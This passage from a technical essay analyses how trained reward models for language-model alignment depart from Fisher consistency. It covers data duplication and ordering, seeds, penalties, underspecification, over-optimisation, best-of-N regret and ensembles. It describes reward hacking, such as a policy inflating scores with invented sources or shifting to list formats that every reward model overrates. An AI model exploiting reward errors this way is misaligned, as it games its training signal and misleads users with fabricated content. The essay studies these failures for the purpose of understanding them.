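Copying every label doesn't change the minimiser of the average logistic loss, because every function's average loss stays the same. But it can change the result of a single pass of gradient descent. Suppose one pair has four labels, three for A and one for B, and training adjusts the score gap u directly, one label at a time, starting from zero with a step size of 0.5. A label for A raises u by 0.5 × (1 − σ(u)), and a label for B lowers it by 0.5 × σ(u). If the label for B comes last, the pass ends with a gap of 0.33. A pass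 through the four labels and then their copies, in the same order, ends with a gap of 0.53. The minimiser is 1.10 in both cases.

The same thing happens at full scale. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the largest training run made one pass through 300,000 comparisons in batches of 600, which gave 500 updates. If every comparison were duplicated, the same procedure would make 1,000 updates and produce a different network. Doubling the batch size and keeping both copies in the same batch would restore the original result, but the batch size would then depend on n.

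### Other inputs to training

A training procedure can pass the duplication test and still depend on more than the empirical distribution. Reordering the data also leaves that distribution unchanged, but moving the label for B from last place to first changes the final gap from 0.33 to 0.49. Fully described, a trained reward model would therefore be a function of the empirical distribution, the number of labels, the initial weights, the order of the data, the random seed and the stopping time.

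A trained reward model depends heavily on its initial weights, which come from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

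Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked one-word answers about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked answers about relationships higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before reward training. When they trained their own reward models from both base models with the same data and settings, the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so the labels may do little to correct the scores of such answers.

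*RewardBench 2* reports a related effect on full responses. Reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model, even when the reward models are separated by training data.

### Fixed and vanishing penalties

A penalty on large scores can move the estimate away from the truth without breaking Fisher's formal requirement. Suppose raters prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, and the developer adds (0.1/2) × (s_A² + s_B²) to the average loss, where s_A and s_B are the two scores. The best scores are equal and opposite, so the penalty equals 0.025u², and the minimum is where

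σ(u) + 0.05u = 0.75.

The solution is a gap of about 0.88 (a 71 per cent preference) instead of 1.10. This rule passes the duplication test and depends only on the distribution, so it is a true functional. It is not Fisher consistent for the log-odds, because it returns 0.88 even for the whole population, but it still ranks A above B.

The weight becomes 10/n instead of 0.1 if the developer adds a fixed penalty to the total loss instead of the average. If exactly 75 per cent of the labels favour A, the estimated gap is then 0.88 with 100 labels, 0.97 with 200 and almost 1.10 with 10,000. The same empirical distribution gives a different estimate at each sample size, so no single functional describes this rule. Its estimates still converge to the true gap as n grows, unlike those made with a fixed weight of 0.1.

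Some fixed penalties barely change the reward gaps a model learns. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. Those scores aren't comparable if each model adds its own arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the researchers penalised the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, with a weight of 0.01. An isolated pair can have any gap without penalty if its scores sum to zero, so the gap stays at 1.10. For three responses with rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, where each pair is compared equally often, no shared constant makes all three sums zero, and the gap between neighbours shrinks from 1.10 to 1.04.

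### Responses that raters never compare

The population loss does not depend on the score of a response that raters never see, but training still gives that response a score. Wills and colleagues state only that the sign of a minimiser matches the majority preference "almost surely", so their result does not cover any pair with zero probability under the comparison distribution.

Suppose a reward model's score is *a* times the length in hundreds of words plus *b* times the number of sources cited. In every comparison, one response is 100 words longer and cites one more source, and raters prefer the longer one 75 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest whenever *a* + *b* = 1.10, so it is impossible to tell from the labels whether raters like both length and sources, like only one, or like one and dislike the other.

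Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts here, so if both start at zero, both end at 0.55. If pretraining left a at 1 and b at 0, they end at 1.05 and 0.05. Measuring length in units of 50 words also changes the result. Starting from zero, 100 words are then worth 0.88 and a source is worth 0.22.

Suppose a language model then learns to add ten invented sources without making the answer any longer. The answer's score rises by 5.5, 0.5 or 2.2, depending on which of these three training runs produced the reward model. A vanishing penalty on a² + b² would set both a and b to 0.55, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. The penalty selects a single solution, but nothing the raters said supports that choice.

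*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) formalized this problem using a simple model of very wide networks with randomly chosen features. In this model, any two random draws of the features lead to predictors with indistinguishable error on data like the training data, but their errors can differ when the test data shift.

### Reward models that differ only in their seed

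Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models, using the same preference data but different seeds. The 25 reward models of the largest size (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

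Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual pairs. Two models that are each wrong on 29 per cent of pairs could disagree on 57 per cent of them. The researchers therefore also had reward models choose the best of several new summaries, and measured how often any two made the same choice.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | Different pretraining seed |
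|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% |

Two random choices from 64 summaries would agree less than 2 per cent of the time, so the models have a lot in common. Some disagreement is harmless, since several of the 64 may be about equally good. A better measure is how much the chosen summary improves on a random one. When reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the summaries, the improvement from choosing among 64 was 76 per cent as large as the choosing model's own scores implied. It was 89 per cent as large when the scoring models had the same pretraining seed as the choosing model, which suggests that they shared some of its errors.

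*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found substantial disagreement even among ten reward models that shared one frozen copy of Gemma and trained only their final layers, of about 2,000 weights each. The score gaps between accepted and rejected responses also varied across models, so the models differed by more than a constant. The logistic loss is convex in the weights of a single linear layer, so if it had a unique minimum on the data, training every model to that minimum on the same labels would have removed the disagreement.

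### Over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly by accident. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to a summary by Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the language model's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO shows a similar decline although it has no separate reward model.

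Eisenstein and colleagues saw the decline with human preference data. They trained a language model to summarise posts using their smallest reward models, then scored the summaries with a much larger reward model. The average score rose from −0.97 to −0.40 when they reduced the drift penalty τ from 0.5 to 0.1, but fell to −1.78 at 0.01. With their largest reward models, the score was still rising at the weakest penalty, but the scoring model was trained on the same preference data and may share their errors.

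How far a developer can safely optimise depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad and colleagues studied this in a simple model where each response's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in reward is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Labels reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward remains at the average whatever the raters choose. The most a language model can gain is therefore the expected advantage of the best relevant response among those 2M, which grows very slowly. With p equal to 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 per cent.

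The reward model in their proof gives every unseen response the average score, so optimising it does no harm. A neural network need not score unseen responses this way, as the invented sources show. Networks also learn about one response from labels on similar ones, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so this test hardly distinguishes between √log M and log M. Because each run made one pass with 600 comparisons per update, the number of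 updates also rose with the amount of data, from one to 500. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more training.

### Low average error and poor choices

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad choices. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one. That response has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 1, higher than any other response. The language model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, so the mean squared error is only 0.0001. Best-of-16 sampling returns this response 0.16 per cent of the time, but best-of-8,192 returns it 56 per cent of the time.

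Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit that applies to every way of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model. Regret is the difference in true reward between a good target policy and the developer's method. Coverage, C, is the average ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the starting model, taken over responses from the target policy. For any method, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error ε² for which regret is at least

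¼ × √(C × ε²).

If the target policy always gives one particular response that the starting model writes once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000. An error of 0.0001 can then make the result worse by at least 0.25.

For best-of-N sampling, regret is bounded by the sum of two terms roughly proportional to C/N and √(N × ε²). Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that they include a good response, but also that they include a badly overrated one. A proposed alternative weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas the usual KL penalty gives an exponential weight. With the right setting, the alternative's guarantee matches the lower limit up to a constant factor and doesn't weaken as more candidates are sampled. That setting depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know.

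*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds best-of-N regret by a quantity that grows with the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learning method, some true reward forces regret with two parts. The first part shrinks as the data grow. More labels don't remove the second, which depends on coverage and on how well the class of reward functions can approximate the true reward.

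Even a perfect ranking of responses does not determine the outcome of reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve a language model more slowly than a much less accurate one. The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, so it cannot be identified from the preference labels alone.

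### Repairs to the definition

One way to extend Fisher's definition to trained networks is to allow a different functional for each sample size n, and require that its value at the true distribution approach the true value as n grows. The vanishing penalty meets this requirement. But the extension relies on limits, which Fisher came to distrust.

Early stopping fits this approach. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies linear models with more features than labeled examples, where the features are normally distributed and the labels follow a logistic model. It proves that with a suitable stopping time, the excess logistic loss goes to zero as the sample size n grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The stopping time depends on n and on the unknown true weights, so the theorem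 describes perfectly tuned early stopping. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) earlier proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer on general data.

Another fix is to train until the weights stop changing, so that the starting point and the order of the data no longer matter. This works if the loss has a single finite minimum. With the four labels above, repeated passes with shrinking steps would converge to 1.10 from any starting point.

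With more features than labels, the weights never stop growing, but Wu and colleagues note that their direction settles on the one that separates the training labels by the widest margin. That direction depends only on which labelled examples appear in the data, so it passes the duplication test and satisfies Fisher's formal requirement. The estimate is still poor, because the logistic loss on new data grows without limit and the predicted probabilities never approach the true ones. For many such problems, any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many labels to classify well, while early stopping, which violates Fisher's requirement, needs only polynomially many.

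A developer might try to get both advantages by replacing the stopping time with an explicit penalty of fixed weight, which gives a true functional. Wu and colleagues show that early stopping and the penalty are not interchangeable, but that their results are related. If each stopping time is matched with a suitable penalty, the ratio of the weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between the vectors is at most 45 degrees.

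One could also treat the seed and data order as random draws, so that training returns a distribution of networks, and ask whether the average network is right. In the example with four labels, averaging over the four possible positions of the label for B gives a gap of 0.42, which is still far from 1.10 and still changes if the developer copies the data. Even with unlimited labels, the gap never settles with a constant step size of 0.5 and is typically about 0.5 away from 1.10. With a constant step size of 0.01, the typical distance is about 0.07.

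### What ensembles can prove

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which approximates an average over seeds. In the summarisation experiment with the smallest reward models and the weakest penalty, a single reward model led to a score of −1.78. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds improved this to −1.31, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds improved it to −0.82. Stronger penalties still did better than either ensemble.

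Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a standard formula. If J models have errors with the same variance v and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

v × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance from v to 0.2v. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.6v, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5v. Further assumptions about how often large errors occur also give a bound on the regret from choosing the best of K candidates. The bound grows with √log K and with the standard deviation of the average error, so a developer with less correlated models can choose among more candidates without raising the bound.

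The models' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates lists by two units, their scores are the same as those accurate models would give if lists really were two units better. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. They suggest using two measures of quality whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

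In the dialogue data used by Eisenstein and colleagues, only about 8 per cent of responses had a list format, with little difference between preferred and rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of five reward models, roughly half of the trained model's responses were lists. All five reward models gave lists higher scores, so low disagreement between them did not show that the scores were right.

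### Fisher consistency as a test of the loss

Fisher consistency is still useful because it can test the loss alone. The theorem of Wills and colleagues concerns every minimiser of the population loss and involves no network, seed or stopping time. If a loss fails the test, its exact minimiser is wrong for the chosen target, and better training brings the network closer to that wrong answer. For example, the hinge loss can't recover preference probabilities with any seed or any number of labels. When a consistent loss gives a poor reward model, the developer can look for the cause in the data, the network or the training.

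The square-root bound on accuracy also holds for a trained network, even though the network isn't a functional of the empirical distribution. However, the bound covers only comparisons like those on which the loss was measured. For example, the three reward models that assigned ten invented sources values of 5.5, 0.5 and 2.2 all have zero excess loss. Telling these models apart would require raters to compare answers with and without the extra sources, which means collecting new labels on what the language model writes after reinforcement learning.
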